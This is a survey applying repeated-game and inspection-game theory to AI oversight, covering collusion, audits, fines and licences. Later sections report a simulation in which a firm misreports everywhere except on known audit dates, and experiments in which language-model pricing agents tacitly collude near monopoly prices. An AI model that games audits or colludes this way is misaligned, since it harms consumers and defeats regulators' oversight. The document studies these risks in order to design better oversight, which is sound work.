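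Delay thus hurts colluders who would otherwise see departures exactly, because it gives an agent more time to profit before the others find out. But it helps colluders who see little in any one round, because it combines weak evidence from several rounds into a stronger test. An overseer choosing between annual and monthly reports would therefore find a long delay useful if the published information is exact, but frequent publication may be safer if the information is noisy and does not identify anyone.

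The same reasoning applies to the overseer's own enforcement. One decision based on a year of inspection records can deter violations all year, provided the developer does not learn its inspection results before the year ends. If it learns in March that it has already passed or failed, it has less reason to behave well for the rest of the year.

### How much information patient agents need

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring Versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, gave a general limit on what agents can sustain with noisy information. In any Nash equilibrium, and for any way in which an agent might deviate,

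deviation gain ≤ √[ δ/(1−δ) × detectability × payoff variance ].

All three quantities are averages over the whole game, with later rounds weighted less. The deviation gain is what the agent would gain within the round by departing from its planned actions. Payoff variance measures how much its payoff varies from round to round in equilibrium. This matters because a signal can only deter an agent if its future payoff depends on that signal. Detectability measures how much the departure changes the probabilities of the signals. Statisticians call it the χ²-divergence, and for an alarm that either sounds or does not, it equals

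(q−f)² / (f(1−f)).

With f = 0.05 and q = 0.25, this is 0.84. Suppose the experts lie together in three quarters of the rounds, after discounting, and are honest in the rest. An expert that was always honest would gain an extra 1 in those three quarters, so the deviation gain is 0.75. Detectability is 0.75 × 0.84 = 0.63. Each expert's payoff is 1 three quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.1875. The inequality then requires δ to be at least 0.83. The trigger strategy above achieved this pattern at δ = 0.87, so the bound is close to the exact threshold.

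The proof tracks how an agent's expected future payoff changes as signals arrive. To deter a departure, these changes must be large and depend on what the agent does. But their total size is limited, because they can only reflect variation in payoffs the agent later receives. An equilibrium can provide strong incentives in one round by making much of the future depend on it, but this leaves weaker incentives for other rounds. Sugaya and Wolitzky therefore bound incentives on average rather than after each history, which gives a sharper result.

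The bound holds regardless of who sees the signals. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove it for a *blind game*, in which only a neutral mediator sees the signals and privately recommends an action to each agent. With this mediator, the agents can sustain any outcome they could sustain by sharing the signals in some other way. So if the signals together contain too little information to sustain an outcome even with the mediator, the agents cannot sustain it through any private arrangement.

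This gives the overseer a target for confidentiality. Suppose all that leaks out is a signal that sounds in 50 per cent of rounds when an expert lies and in 50.5 per cent when it is honest. Its detectability is 0.0001. The experts' payoffs lie between −1 and 2, so their variance is at most 2.25. If λ is the discounted share of rounds in which an expert lies, the bound becomes

λ ≤ 2.25 × 0.0001 × δ/(1−δ).

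An expert can lie in at most 2.2 per cent of rounds when the discount factor δ is 0.99, and in at most 22 per cent when it is 0.999. Agents who discount the future a tenth as much need only about a tenth of the information, so an overseer facing more patient agents must keep correspondingly tighter secrecy.

Sugaya and Wolitzky also proved a partial converse. When signals are public and detectability is large relative to 1−δ, agents can sustain any payoffs that make everyone better off than in a one-round equilibrium. In the simplest version of this result, each agent's action produces its own independent signal, so it is clear whose conduct a signal concerns. The complaints about the two experts, by contrast, did not show who had been honest. This is why collusion still failed with monthly rounds, even though they reduced the information and the discounting in each round by about the same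 factor and so barely changed the ratio.

The bound assumes that every signal can occur whatever the agents do, so it does not apply to the first example, where an alarm proved a departure. Rare but conclusive signals can be more useful to colluders than frequent but vague ones. With δ = 0.99, colluders need to catch only about 1 per cent of departures if there are no false alarms.

Publishing totals instead of individual reports also reduces information, but mainly in large groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky, in *Repeated games with many players*, show that when independent noise affects each player, cooperation is impossible if the monitoring system's *channel capacity* per player is much smaller than the discount rate. Channel capacity is the most information that the signals can carry about what the players did. If 1,000 agents each report "low" or "high" and the overseer publishes only the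 number of "high" reports, the 1,001 possible totals carry at most about 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per agent. With three agents, the four possible totals can carry up to 2 bits, or 0.67 per agent. A regulator of a few large AI developers therefore gains much less from publishing totals than one that oversees thousands of small firms.

### When agents catch one another's lies for the overseer

Agents who observe nothing about one another cannot help the overseer. When not all agents know the state, Lee and Sabourian instead use the agents' own payoffs as evidence.

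Suppose developer 1 privately knows that its model is dangerous but reports it as safe and avoids an audit. If the model then causes incidents that drive customers away from the whole industry, developer 2 notices the loss. A target is *identifiable* if, whenever one agent lies about its private information while the others are honest, some other agent's payoff differs from what it would have been had the report been true. That agent learns that somebody lied, but not necessarily who.

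Lee and Sabourian use this in a regime with two stages per round.

1. The agents report their private information, and the overseer enacts the target's outcome for those reports.
2. After learning their payoffs, the agents each say whether they have detected a lie, which Lee and Sabourian call raising a flag. They also name a number, as in the earlier regime with exits.

If any agent raises a flag, the overseer permanently imposes a fixed outcome that all agents like less on average than the target. If nobody raises a flag, the numbers have the same effects as before. In the first round, agents only report numbers and the overseer enacts a fixed outcome, because agents who could also raise flags from the start might all do so immediately.

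The order within each round matters. If the agents named their numbers before anyone could raise a flag, an agent could lie and take its exit at once, and the others would have no chance to punish it.

Let ρ again be the largest difference an outcome can make to an agent in one round, and suppose the bad outcome costs every agent more than ε per round compared with the target. A lie gains at most ρ once and loses more than ε in each later round. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium if

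δ > ρ/(ρ+ε).

For example, if ρ = 4 and a permanent hold on releases reduces each developer's payoff by slightly more than 3 per round, any δ above 4/7 is enough.

Identifiability replaces *incentive compatibility*, the usual requirement that honesty be an agent's best choice within a single round if the others are honest. That requirement often conflicts with efficiency when one agent's information affects another's payoff. Under the flag regime, the threat of the bad outcome keeps an agent honest even when a lie would benefit it in the current round. Lee and Sabourian prove that this replacement works for an efficient target if the agents are patient, the bad outcome is available, and at least two agents would rather control every decision than have the target. Every equilibrium then gives the agents their expected target payoffs from round 2 onwards.

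The method has two weaknesses that matter for safety. A single mistaken flag ends the relationship on bad terms for everyone. The method also requires the other agents to notice a lie by the end of the round, but a dangerous model may do no visible harm for years. If they notice a lie only with probability q, the threshold in the simple calculation rises to ρ/(ρ+qε). With the same numbers and a 1 per cent chance that the lie causes a visible accident, the threshold rises from 0.57 to about 0.993. The method works better for frequent small harms than for rare disasters, unless the developers can inspect one another's models without waiting for an accident.

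Identifiability cannot hold when each agent's payoff depends only on its own information, because then nobody else feels the effects of a lie. Lee and Sabourian suggest that the agents could watch for reports whose frequencies differ too much from the expected ones, as in the statistical tests of the previous section.

What agents know about one another can help or hurt the overseer. If they know the facts that the others are reporting on, such as how dangerous a model is, they can expose a lie. But if they know what the others told the overseer, they can punish whoever exposed the lie.

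### Disclosure as part of the rules

Mezzetti and Renou assume that after each round the overseer publicly and truthfully reveals everything it knows: the messages, the outcome and the mechanism. They note that letting the overseer choose how much to reveal "can only enlarge" the set of targets it can implement, because it could still choose to reveal everything.

The gain from secrecy can be large. Under full disclosure, the overseer can break the two experts' joint lie only if the discount factor δ is below 2/3. If it could hide every report and its effects, the original mechanism would keep the experts honest at any δ, since neither could respond to what the other had said. Lee and Sabourian's result that patient agents can defeat any inefficient target also relies on agents seeing one another's messages. Secrecy is therefore most valuable to an overseer, such as a safety regulator, whose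 target the agents would jointly like to avoid. An overseer with an efficient target can use Lee and Sabourian's exits and disclose everything.

Messages are easier to hide than their consequences. Suppose three developers have agreed to report "low", and one of them secretly tells the regulator that risk is high. If the regulator then orders an audit, the other two know that someone broke the agreement. The regulator can protect the informant by also ordering audits at random when all three report "low", so that an audit no longer proves that someone broke the agreement.

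The formula for alarms without names shows how many random audits this takes. Let s be what the joint lie is worth to each developer per round, after allowing for the random audits, and let g be what a developer gains in the current round by informing. If the regulator orders random audits with probability f and always orders one after a tip, false alarms cost the colluders at least gf/(1−f) per round. The lie is no longer worth sustaining when this exceeds s, which happens when

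f > s/(s+g).

If g equals s, the regulator has to audit more than half of the rounds in which everyone reports low risk. If it pays informants enough to make g nine times s, auditing slightly more than a tenth is enough. Both results assume that the developers cannot find out who informed and can only punish everyone alike. A large reward also tempts developers to give false tips, so the regulator should pay only if the audit confirms the risk.

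If reports, rewards and exits are confidential, agents cannot easily tell whether the overseer is following the rules it announced. An informant who doubts that the overseer will pay, or will keep the tip secret, has less reason to come forward. The overseer could have an independent auditor check the full record and publish only whether the overseer followed its rules. Agents could then check the overseer's compliance without learning who reported what.

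## Can repeated inspection make AI developers comply?

A regulator can send inspectors to check whether a developer follows a safety rule, and fine it if it does not, rather than rely only on what the developer says about a model's risk. Inspections are expensive, so the regulator wants to inspect only developers that break the rule, while a developer wants to break the rule only when nobody inspects.

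### Why a larger fine may not reduce violations

The *inspection game* models the conflict between a developer and a regulator. In each round, the developer decides whether to comply with a rule, and the regulator simultaneously decides whether to inspect. A developer that breaks the rule gains G and does harm H to the public. An inspection costs the regulator c and detects a violation with probability d. If the regulator detects a violation, it prevents the harm and collects a fine F.

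A hypothetical developer has a yearly turnover of €40bn. It gains €0.5bn from a violation, which causes €1bn of harm. The fine is 3 per cent of turnover, or €1.2bn. An inspection costs €0.05bn and finds half of all violations. The table gives the average payoffs in billions of euros, with the developer's first. The regulator's payoff includes harm and inspection costs but not the money from fines.

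| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer complies | 0, −0.05 | 0, 0 |
| Developer violates | −0.1, −0.55 | 0.5, −1 |

If the developer is sure to comply, the regulator saves money by not inspecting. But if the regulator never inspects, the developer does better by breaking the rules, and then an inspection is worth its cost. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, so both sides have to randomise.

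Let q be the probability of an inspection and p the probability of a violation. The developer randomises only if violating and complying are equally good, which requires qdF = G. The regulator randomises only if an inspection prevents exactly as much harm as it costs, which requires pdH = c. Therefore

q = G/(dF) and p = c/(dH).

With the numbers above, the regulator inspects in 83 per cent of rounds and the developer violates in 10 per cent. Doubling the fine halves the inspection rate to 42 per cent but leaves the violation rate at 10 per cent. The fine does not appear in the formula for p because the regulator gains nothing from it. A higher fine at first makes the developer violate less often, but the regulator responds by inspecting less until the violation rate returns to its original level.

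If the regulator keeps the fines, however, an inspection that finds a violation is worth H + F to it, and the violation rate becomes c/(d(H+F)). That rate is 4.5 per cent with a fine of €1.2bn and 2.9 per cent with a fine of €2.4bn.

### Announcing the inspection rate

The regulator can avoid this result by committing to an inspection rate in advance. If it announces a rate slightly above 83 per cent and sticks to it, the developer complies in every round. The regulator then spends about €42m per round on inspections, whereas inspections and harm together cost it €100m in the equilibrium without commitment. A higher fine is now useful because it lowers the rate the regulator has to announce.

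*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding et al., 2026) compares announced with secret inspection for *machine unlearning*, which means removing a person's data from a model already trained on it. Privacy laws in the EU and China give people a right to deletion, but thorough unlearning makes a model less accurate, so its operator has a reason to skimp. In the paper's setup, the operator chooses a level ε, with lower values meaning more thorough deletion. The auditor runs m independent tests, each of which misses the remaining traces with probability e^(−ε). If any test finds something, the operator pays a fine and has to redo the deletion properly.

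The auditor in this model wants thorough deletion, but it also wants fines to exceed the cost of testing. When it tests in secret, changing the number of tests cannot influence the operator, so the auditor simply chooses the number that brings in the most money. If the fine is 20 times the cost of a test, its choices are:

| Operator's ε | Number of tests | Chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
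| 0.1 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 95% |

Careless deletion is easy to detect, so an auditor needs fewer tests to find it. The auditor may therefore test less when more people ask for deletion, because full compliance becomes more burdensome and the operator deletes less thoroughly. In simulations based on a small model that recognises handwritten digits, this happened with the fine unchanged once requests covered more than 4.5 per cent of the training data.

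Lin and colleagues prove that the auditor always does better by announcing the number of tests, since it could announce the number it would have chosen in secret. But an auditor that cares enough about its budget will announce a lower number, and the operator will then delete less thoroughly. In the simulations, both the auditor and the operator gained from the announcement. The people whose data stayed in the model are not players in this game and are protected only as far as the auditor gives weight to their interests. Because commitment benefits the auditor, it is good for safety only if the auditor values safety more than revenue.

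### What a developer loses after a violation

Repetition gives the regulator a further penalty. Suppose a developer with a clean record enjoys lighter supervision, such as less paperwork and faster approvals, worth V per round. If the regulator detects a violation, the developer pays the fine and loses V in every later round. That loss is worth δV + δ²V + … = δV/(1−δ) today, so the developer complies if

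qd(F + δV/(1−δ)) ≥ G.

If V is €0.1bn and δ is 0.9, the lost benefit is worth €0.9bn. This lowers the detection chance qd that the regulator needs from 42 per cent (0.5/1.2) to 24 per cent (0.5/2.1). If each inspection finds half of all violations, the regulator needs to inspect in 48 per cent of rounds instead of 83 per cent.

The more patient the developer, the lower the chance of detection needed to make it comply. For the developer with yearly reviews and δ = 0.625 from an earlier section, the chance would have to be 37 per cent, while for one with δ = 0.99 it would have to be only 4.5 per cent. The inequality covers a developer acting alone, not several that collude.

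The idea of using a firm's record in this way comes from Harrington's *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988). Harrington wanted to explain why firms in the United States complied with pollution rules much of the time, even though the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it observed and the expected penalties were small compared with the cost of compliance (summarised in *Regulatory dealing*).

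In Harrington's model, a regulator sorts firms into two groups with different inspection rates and fines. A firm that violates in the lenient group moves to the strict one, and a firm that complies in the strict group can return. A simple version shows how this can make a limited fine a stronger deterrent. Suppose violations in the lenient group have a 20 per cent chance of detection and carry no fine, while violations in the strict group carry the €1.2bn fine. A developer that complies in the strict group has a 20 per cent chance per round of returning to the lenient one.

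A developer that violates in the lenient group and complies in the strict one gains D from being in the lenient group, where

D = G + δ(1 − 0.2 − 0.2)D, which gives D = 0.5/0.46 ≈ €1.09bn.

Complying in the strict group gives the developer a 20 per cent chance of this gain in the next round, and that chance is worth about €0.2bn today. The expected fine has to offset only the remaining €0.3bn, so a 25 per cent chance of detection is enough. The developer spends half its time in each group and therefore complies half the time, even though the average chance of detection is only about 23 per cent. If the regulator applied that average rate and the full fine to everyone, whatever their record, the expected fine would be €0.27bn and the developer would never comply.

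Compliance half the time may be good progress against pollution but is not enough if a single violation can be disastrous. In this version, developers value being in the lenient group because they can break the rules there. A safety regulator has to make a clean record valuable in some other way and inspect the lenient group often enough to deter violations.

It also has to decide how easily a violator can regain good standing. The table uses the earlier figures for V, F and G to show the detection chance needed in each group for a developer to comply in both.

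| Chance of return per round | Lenient group | Strict group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 24% | 42% |
| 20% | 33% | 36% |
| 100% | 39% | 34% |

The threat of permanently losing status is the strongest deterrent, but once a developer has lost its status, only the fine restrains it.

The evidence for Harrington's mechanism is mixed. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had laboratory participants move between two such groups. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, which they attribute to participants not calculating perfectly. *Regulatory dealing* explains the original puzzle differently, suggesting that the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for more compliance elsewhere. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's results may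 not hold without his assumption that firms are identical and their compliance costs are known. This matters for AI because a regulator can hardly know what a developer gains by skipping a test. If the gain in the example were €0.8bn instead of €0.5bn, the required detection chance would be 38 per cent, and a regulator that had settled on 24 per cent would not deter the developer.

### Inspections that a developer can see coming

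In the inequality, the regulator sets the chance of detection, but a developer can lower it by choosing when and how to break the rule. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated this for a firm that reports a figure about its conduct every six months for six years. They based the setting loosely on the EU's rules for online platforms. In some of the 12 rounds, an auditor compares the report with the true figure and flags any gap too large to be sampling error. They ran five ways of misreporting against five audit policies, 30 times each.

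A firm that always adds 5 percentage points to its figure fails its first audit, but a firm that knows the audit dates can report honestly in those rounds and add the 5 points in all the others. None of the five policies detected this. One policy switches to auditing every round after an audit finds a suspicious gap, but its audits never found one. When the auditor drew the dates at random and kept them private, it caught the firm in every run, whether the firm misreported all the time or tried to guess the dates. A regulator should therefore announce how often it will inspect but keep the dates secret.

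A firm can also weaken the evidence. In the simulation, a report based on 1,000 cases has a margin of error of about 3 points, and one based on 100 cases has a margin of almost 10. A firm that cuts its sample to 100 can therefore hide a 5-point misstatement even if the auditor checks every round. A minimum sample size stops this, but it also flags firms that have few cases for legitimate reasons.

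Burnat and Davidson did not give the firm payoffs or let it react to the auditor's findings, so their results show which tricks defeat which audits, but not which ones a real firm would use. They still identify a weakness that fines cannot fix, because no fine will deter violations in rounds where the developer can reduce its chance of detection to zero.

### Rules that no licence can enforce

A regulator could make it unprofitable for violators to enter the market instead of punishing them. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* by Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), a provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence, which limits its earnings based on its model's test results. The regulator sees only these results. It wants licences under which a provider with a non-compliant model cannot expect to recover the fee, while every provider with a compliant model can expect a profit.

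Singh and colleagues prove that such licences exist if and only if the non-compliant distributions of test results form a *credal set*. A credal set is closed, so borderline cases count as non-compliant, and convex, so a random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant.

Many sensible rules fail this condition. Suppose a rule requires an error rate below 10 per cent for each of two groups of users. Model A has error rates of 4 and 14 per cent, and model B has 14 and 4, so both break the rule. A provider that picks A or B by coin toss for each query has an error rate of 9 per cent for each group, so it complies.

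In this case, no set of licences can keep out both bad models and still admit the compliant mixture. A provider's expected earnings from the mixture are the average of what it would earn with A and with B under the same licence. If a provider cannot recover the fee with either model, it cannot recover it with the mixture, so the regulator turns away a provider that complies. If a provider can profit from the mixture, it can also profit from at least one of the two bad models.

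The same problem arises with most checklists, where failing any one item makes a model non-compliant. The regulator can treat all such mixtures as violations, but this also excludes some providers that meet every item. Or it can replace the checklist with a limit on a single average, such as a weighted error rate over both groups. That rule is enforceable, but it lets good results for one group offset bad results for the other.

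When a rule does meet the condition, the regulator can update the licence's value after each test. Suppose a model must be more than 90 per cent accurate. The licence starts at the value of the entry fee. Each correct answer multiplies it by 1.05 and each mistake by 0.55. For a model that is exactly 90 per cent accurate, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so its provider cannot expect to earn more than the fee. For a model that is 95 per cent accurate, the licence typically grows about 27-fold over 200 tests, subject to the regulator's cap.

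Singh and colleagues tested a related licence, with a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, on two image classifiers that had to tell water birds from land birds. The classifier trained to do well on unusual backgrounds reached the cap, while the one that relied on the background never recovered its fee.

One advantage of this scheme is that the provider pays first, so nobody has to collect a fine later. But it works only if the tests resemble real use and the provider needs the licence to get everything it wants. A developer that profits from using a dangerous model internally could ignore the scheme.

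### When users do the punishing

Users can also give developers a reason to keep a clean record by leaving those that harm them. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models a community whose members choose between two AI agents. The first seeks approval and makes users believe that it did what they asked. The second checks every possible action for harm, and sometimes changes the request or refuses it. At first the second agent seems less helpful, while the harm from the first is scattered and hard to see. Members share their experiences and tend to switch to whichever agent looks better.

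Under certain conditions on how readily people notice the experience of others, the audited agent almost certainly takes over once its adoption passes a critical level, but until then the community drifts back to the approval-seeking agent. The community has to be small enough to reach that level by chance before its resources run out. Pressure from users may therefore never build up, even if everyone would be better off once it had.

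Full adoption of the audited agent brings a different risk, because in this model the community then never switches back. The agent's checks guarantee only that its actions are no worse than refusing when scored by its own weights. Suppose it counts deception three times as heavily as aggression, while the community does the opposite. An action that reduces deception by 2 and increases aggression by 3 scores 3 × 2 − 3 = +3 for the agent and 2 − 3 × 3 = −7 for the community. The community would keep using the agent despite this harm. The same can happen with harms that appear only after everyone has switched.

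This work is theoretical, with no data on real users, and the regulator plays only a minor role in it. It suggests that V in the deterrence inequality can come from the market only if many users notice violations at about the same time.

### Threats that the regulator would rather not carry out

Once a developer complies because it expects inspections, the regulator could save €50m by skipping the next inspection. But if developers expect the regulator to skip it, they have no reason to comply.

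The prospect of losses in later rounds can make the regulator carry out the inspections it announces. Suppose that after it skips one, nobody believes its announcements and both sides return to the equilibrium without commitment. The regulator saves €50m once and then loses about €58m in every later round, the difference between €100m and €42m. It does better by carrying out the inspections if its own discount factor is at least 0.46. This requires developers to be able to tell whether it skipped any. The regulator could draw the inspection dates in advance, leave the sealed list with a third party and publish it afterwards. Developers could then check that every inspection on the list took place, without knowing the dates beforehand.

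Vartiainen (2007), in *Repeated implementation and complexity considerations*, studies an overseer that cannot make binding commitments. Two agents send messages forever, and no single message settles the outcome, because the overseer can always let them continue. Only what the agents do infinitely often affects the outcome, as if they were completely patient. Vartiainen proves that a version of the folk theorem then determines what the overseer can implement. For some one-round game, the overseer has to accept every outcome that gives both agents at least what they can guarantee themselves in that game.

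Suppose the options are a staged release, a self-test and a hold. The overseer wants to allow exactly the outcomes that are efficient for the two agents and no worse for either than a hold. If both agents rank the staged release first, the self-test second and the hold last, the overseer wants to allow only the staged release. To exclude the self-test, the game must let one of the agents, say agent 1, guarantee itself the staged release. Now suppose agent 2 comes to prefer the self-test to the staged release. Both options are then efficient, and the overseer wants to allow both. But agent 1's ranking has not changed, so it can still guarantee itself the staged release, which excludes the self-test. An overseer with commitment, however, can implement this rule.

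Without commitment, the overseer can still use a simple veto. Both agents name an outcome, and the hold applies unless they agree permanently. This allows any outcome that both like at least as much as the hold, including inefficient ones. Vartiainen also shows that if the agents choose the simpler of two equally good strategies, the overseer can recover every rule that is implementable in Nash equilibrium. The agents then no longer use the elaborate threats behind the folk theorem. This result may fail if agents would accept a slightly worse outcome for a simpler strategy, rather than using simplicity only to break ties.

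Even if an overseer would keep its word, everyone involved may want to change the rules. Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1992), in *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences*, examined this problem for a seller and a buyer who sign a contract before they know what the good will be worth to each of them. Both later learn the two values, but a court cannot verify them. In an example they take from Jean Tirole, the seller must first invest 1.2, and the buyer will value the good at either 1 or 2 with equal probability. No fixed price lets the seller expect to recover the investment. A price of 1 or less is too low, and at a higher price the buyer buys only if the value is 2, so the seller expects at most 1. Charging 0.9 when the value is 1 and 1.7 when it is 2 would bring in 1.3 on average, but these prices depend on a value the court cannot verify.

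The contract can solve this by letting each side challenge the other's claim about its value. If the seller overstates its value, the buyer challenges with a lower offer, which the seller prefers to no sale. If the seller told the truth, it rejects the lower offer and the buyer loses the deal. Rubinstein and Wolinsky show that contracts of this kind can implement any pricing rule that keeps the price between the two values and never lowers it when either value rises.

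But after a false challenge, both parties would rather trade than carry out the threat. If they can renegotiate without losing anything, the threat isn't credible, and the contract can only set a fixed price. Once a sale is certain, the seller always wants a higher price and the buyer a lower one, whatever the good is worth to them, so the price cannot depend on those values. If renegotiation takes time, the full range of prices is possible again. The contract can threaten a harmful delay, and the parties will keep to the contract as long as no new deal reached one period later would leave both better off.

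Some of a regulator's penalties are more open to renegotiation than others. A fine moves money from the developer to the regulator, so they have no joint reason to cancel it. Strict supervision burdens both, so both may want to end it early, and a hold on releases may also hurt customers. If the regulator in the example relaxes its supervision three rounds after a violation, the lost benefit falls from €0.9bn to €0.24bn, and the required chance of detection rises from 24 to 35 per cent. A slow formal procedure for restoring a developer's status would therefore make the penalty more credible.

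### The laws and promises of 2026

The example's invented fine of 3 per cent matches a real limit. Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide yearly turnover, or €15m if that is more. Actual fines may be much lower. At a tenth of the maximum, the developer in the example would pay €0.12bn, which would not deter a gain of €0.5bn even if detection were certain. If the developer also lost the €0.9bn benefit when caught, deterrence would require a 49 per cent chance of detection. Experience with European privacy law is not encouraging. According to figures cited by Lin and colleagues, only 1.3 per cent of investigations by data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, and authorities later reduced many of those.

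New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026). It caps penalties at $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. The higher penalty for later violations follows Harrington's logic, but both amounts are negligible for a developer of this size. Almost all of the deterrence would have to come from the developer's other losses. With V as above, the required chance of detection would be about 55 per cent.

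Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. If a round lasts a year, a yearly audit makes q equal to 1, so the outcome depends on what share of violations the audit finds and what happens after it finds one. Simulations by Burnat and Davidson suggest that an audit on a known date will find little unless it also covers the rest of the year.

Evaluators who work inside a company could be much better at detecting violations. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed such evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and committed his company to the proposal. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, September 2026). But the inequality multiplies the chance of detection by the penalty, so even perfect detection won't deter violations that have no consequences.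 The evaluators would need the right to publish their findings or report them to someone with power to act. They would also need protection against dismissal, since an evaluator who depends on the company's invitation has a reason to be lenient.

Anthropic had already changed a voluntary promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing AI, used to include a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (February 2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that a rewrite had dropped this pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace of development, and the world could become less safe.

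That argument is serious, and it has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma. But a developer gains most from breaking a promise to pause when its rivals are close, which is also when others most need to rely on the promise. Anthropic had written the policy and could rewrite it, and others could punish it for doing so only by trusting it less.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (NDTV Profit, September 2026) described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Public statements suggest the signatories had different reasons for signing. Trump wanted the firms to police themselves and vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.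 Amodei had called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and Altman had agreed with him. OpenAI had also asked for mandatory national rules earlier that month (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*).

An auditor under the accord may find violations, but the accord sets no fine for them. A company that wanted others to rely on its signature could deposit money with a third party and forfeit it if the auditor finds a breach. If the auditor finds half of all violations and the company has nothing else to lose, a €1bn deposit would be enough to offset a €0.5bn gain from breaking the accord.

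## Do AI systems behave like the agents in these theorems?

A regulator can usually treat a company as a single player, because the same company gains from a violation and pays the fine. AI systems fit the theory less easily. The theorems assume agents that have definite preferences, remember earlier rounds, weigh the future by a discount factor δ and remain the same agents. A language model takes its goal partly from its current instructions and has no memory of earlier calls unless someone supplies it. Many copies may run at once, and the developer may soon replace the model.

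### Pricing agents that avoid price wars

Two sellers who could both keep prices high, but would each gain by undercutting the other, face much the same problem as the two developers in the prisoner's dilemma. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, let language models play this game for 300 periods. In each period, each model set a price for its firm and then saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. The researchers instructed each model to maximise long-run profit, without suggesting collusion or revealing that the rival was an AI system. The models could communicate only through their prices.

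The main experiment used GPT-4, with 21 runs for each of two versions of the instructions. Prices settled above the one-round Nash equilibrium under both versions, and profits came close to the monopoly level under one. GPT-4 is now an old model, but in the paper's August 2026 version the results also hold for GPT-5.2.

The theory allows this outcome. With the experiment's demand function, each firm earns about 22 per period at the one-round equilibrium price and 34 at the monopoly price. A firm that undercuts a rival charging the monopoly price can earn 41. By the usual formula for trigger strategies, the two firms can sustain the monopoly price if δ is at least 0.4.

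The agents' reactions fit the theory less well. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price responded to its rival's previous price. Under the more collusive instructions, a rival's price cut of 1 lowered the agent's price by 0.10 in the next period, and the effect roughly halved in each period after that. This resembles a mild punishment. A firm that undercut the monopoly price for one period would gain about 7, and by this estimate the rival's response would cost it less than 3 in total. It could even undercut permanently and earn about 39 per period instead of 34. However, the estimate comes from ordinary price movements, and a large cut might have provoked a harsher response.

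The agents may have kept prices high because they expected worse retaliation than they would have faced. Each agent wrote plans for its next period, and some warned against starting a price war. Fish and colleagues tested whether such plans affected prices by resetting the game to an earlier period, replacing an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars and deleting its other notes. Across 3,024 such trials, the next price rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much.

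An overseer who relies on the thresholds in the theorems may therefore underestimate the risk of collusion. If agents overestimate the punishment for deviating, they can keep colluding at a discount factor too low to sustain collusion among fully rational agents. Agents can also collude by means other than pricing. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that chose how much of several goods to produce divided the markets among themselves.

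### Preferences that depend on the wording

Both versions of the instructions in the pricing experiment gave the agents the same main goal. One version repeated that they should do nothing to undermine profitability. The other mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". GPT-4 could already state this when asked, but agents whose instructions included it charged much lower prices.

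Such sensitivity is a problem for regimes that rely on exact payoffs. Lee and Sabourian's exits, for example, have to be worth exactly as much to an agent as the target. If rewording the instructions changes how the agent acts, an exit that matches the target under one wording may be worth too much or too little under another. A regime that collects an agent's preferences once and relies on them forever has a similar problem, because the operator can change the instructions after the report.

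Earlier models could be even harder to describe by a payoff table. According to *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whether the benefits of cooperation were large or small compared with its cost. Payments and penalties cannot steer an agent that does not respond to payoffs. GPT-4 responded to both the payoffs and the story around the game. In an example from *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, it cooperated in a one-round prisoner's dilemma between friends, giving the reason that it would have no later chance to repair the friendship. Standard theory treats the lack of a later round as a reason to defect.

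In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), language models played a user, a developer and a regulator for ten rounds. The user decides whether to trust an AI product, the developer whether to comply with safety rules, and the regulator whether to enforce them. The payoffs below apply when the user trusts the product and enforcement is cheap. The developer's payoff comes first, and b is the regulator's reward for catching a violation.

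| | Regulator is strict | Regulator is lenient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer complies | 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5, 4 |
| Developer violates | 2.5, 3 + b | 4, 4 |

A user who trusts the product gets a payoff of 4 if it is safe and either −0.4 or 0.8 if it is unsafe, depending on the version of the game. A user who does not trust the product gets 0.

When b is greater than 1, this is an inspection game. In its one-round equilibrium with a trusting user, the regulator is strict a third of the time and the developer violates with probability 0.5/(b − 0.5). A larger reward for the regulator should therefore reduce violations and give users more reason to trust the product. With GPT-4o in all three roles, however, distrust became more common as the reward rose. Developers and regulators mostly cooperated at first but less in later rounds, and users' trust was low throughout. With Mistral Large, cooperation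 and trust fell at first but recovered after a few rounds, and all three roles tended to cooperate.

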